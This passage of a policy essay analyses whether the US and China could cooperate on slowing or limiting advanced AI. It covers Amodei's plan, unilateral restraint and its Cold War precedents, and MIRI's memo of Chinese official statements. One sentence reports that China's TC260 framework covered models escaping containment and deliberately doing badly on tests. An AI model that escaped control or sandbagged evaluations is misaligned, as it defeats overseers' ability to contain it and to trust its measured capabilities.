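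A slowdown combined with chip controls would require more of China than an equal slowdown, because the gap in computing power could widen while both sides held back. If China agreed to a verified slowdown on those terms, it would be accepting second place for as long as the arrangement lasted. Amodei's third step depends on the mutual-limits claim if it means equal limits, but on something close to the priority claim if it requires an American lead.

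Chinese commentators noticed the condition. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Party newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". An article from Fudan University in Shanghai examined the commercial interests and political considerations behind some of Anthropic's other policy proposals. American critics have raised the problem too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

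There is a serious case for Amodei's condition. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial lead in computing power. A country with a comfortable lead can risk slowing down, whereas one only a few weeks ahead might not dare to. But export controls are Beijing's main complaint, so relaxing them is the most obvious thing to offer in exchange for limits. Amodei rules that out in advance, which makes his third step harder to reach.

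### American restraint without checks

Very few people propose that the United States slow down and trust China to follow. The idea appears mostly in the arguments of people who reject it, such as Bessent's remark that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. Scher and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of a halt, also reject it. They estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

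The best case for it dates from the Cold War. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side make a small concession, announce it publicly, invite the other side to match it, and go further only if the other side did. Something like this happened in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of America's short-range nuclear weapons and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts, without a treaty or inspections. But by then both governments had their own reasons to get rid of those weapons, so the cuts may not have been very "deep" in Downs and colleagues' sense.

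Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the 1972 treaty that banned them did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. Soviet leaders had good reason to fear plague and smallpox, but they carried on, partly because they suspected that the Americans were cheating too.

If nobody can check whether China is holding back, China would have to pass up the chance to gain ground in secret, which is the sacrifice the priority claim describes. One reply, in the spirit of Osgood, is that a small step gives up little and might show how China responds. For example, Washington could announce that its companies would delay one kind of experiment in self-improving AI for three months. But outsiders couldn't tell whether Chinese companies had stopped the experiments, only whether they had released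 fewer models.

Some Americans might favour slowing down even if China didn't follow, because they think most of the danger comes from American laboratories. The only thing they need to assume about China is that it wouldn't make the world much more dangerous by catching up.

### MIRI's memo of Chinese statements

MIRI's memo is useful evidence of what China has offered. MIRI collected the statements to show that Beijing wants to coordinate, so it would have had every reason to include an official's offer to give up an AI capability. The memo listed twelve items in July 2026. In October, MIRI added one from TC260's new framework and corrected the memo by dropping its claim that Xi had warned in Shanghai of AI escaping human control. The memo now only quotes him.

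The table sorts the items by the words that MIRI quotes or reports.

| Item | Fear of loss of control? | Willing to talk? | Offers to forgo a capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi in Shanghai, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vice-Premier Ding at Davos, 2025 | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Xi with Biden, 2024 | Only over nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes: AI control of nuclear weapons |
| TC260 framework, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
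| Ambassador Zhang at the UN, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, but he wanted the world to prevent killing by autonomous machines |
| Premier Li Qiang in Shanghai, 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Foreign ministry, 2023 and 2025 | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Unclear | Yes | No |
| China's AI safety institute and its scientists, 2025 | Yes, from the scientists | Yes | No |
| Yi Zeng at the UN, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
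| Yi Zeng's signatures and interview, 2023–2024 | Yes | No | He signed a call for a pause, but not for the state |
| Yi Zeng and Xue Lan with Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xiao Qian, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |

The officials mostly express a willingness to talk. In July 2025, for example, Li asked for a global framework "that has broad consensus as soon as possible", a request that could apply to almost any international problem. China, the United States and many other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. It says that AI should be safe and that countries should cooperate on its risks.

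The scientists express fear most vividly. In the panel with Sanders, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Among bodies with official standing, TC260 gave the most specific warning. In its voluntary framework, it asked whether the speed and direction of AI's evolution "may exceed human anticipation and control", and covered reports of models that broke out of containment or deliberately did badly on tests.

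Xi's nuclear pledge is the only official item that involves giving something up, and China gave up almost nothing by making it. Zhang came closest to proposing a larger sacrifice when he said the world must ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". A ban on such weapons would take a real military capability away from China, but he didn't offer for China to go first or suggest how anyone could verify compliance.

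The memo is therefore decent evidence that China's leaders fear uncontrollable AI, and good evidence that China will talk. It contains no official offer by China to limit the training of advanced AI, either alone or with the United States. That doesn't show that China would refuse such a limit, since the United States is not known to have proposed one.

### What the sceptics have to show

Sceptics of cooperation usually dispute the priority claim. If they are entirely right, and China's leaders would never give up any advantage to make AI safer, then it would not work for America to hold back without checking that China was doing the same. Nor would a version of Amodei's plan in which China agreed to stay behind.

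The incident channel would survive, because even a government that cares only about its position doesn't want a war over a malfunction. So would exchanges of test methods, though the Americans would have to be more careful about what they shared, since China would use anything that helped it catch up. Tegmark's argument would hold only for systems that the leaders were almost sure they couldn't control, because they would accept the risk with any others.

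It is less clear whether verified limits need sacrifice. A government that will never give up advantage can still accept a limit that leaves its position no worse, and MIRI's treaty might improve China's. Such a government would refuse if it expected to win the race. Remler doubts that Beijing would negotiate from a perceived disadvantage. This is a serious objection, but it concerns what China expects from a deal, so better terms might answer it. Proof that Xi puts advantage first would not settle whether China would accept such a deal.

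Sceptics could make a more damaging argument, that nobody can verify a limit on AI. If that is true, each side would keep a treaty only if it wanted to, and MIRI's proposal would need the priority claim after all. This argument doesn't depend on what Xi fears. Better verification, however, would make cooperation possible with leaders who are much less frightened and much more competitive than the partnership argument assumes.

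| Proposal | Claim it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channels and shared warnings | A mild form of the fear claim, or fear of a war that starts by mistake | Fairly good: China agreed to a channel in 2026, but there is no public record of it reporting an incident |
| Exchange of safety research and test methods | An interest in safer models, for which fear is one possible reason | Moderate: years of unofficial talks, but no announced official exchange of methods |
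| Each state restrains its own most dangerous systems | The fear claim, plus a belief that the system really would escape | Moderate for the fear, weak for the belief |
| Equal limits with verification (MIRI) | The mutual-limits claim, and limits that inspectors can check | Untested: neither government is known to have offered such a limit |
| Pacing with the American lead protected (Amodei) | Close to the priority claim | Weak: Chinese state media treated the plan as an attempt to hold China back |
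| American restraint that China follows unchecked | The priority claim | No public evidence that China would follow |
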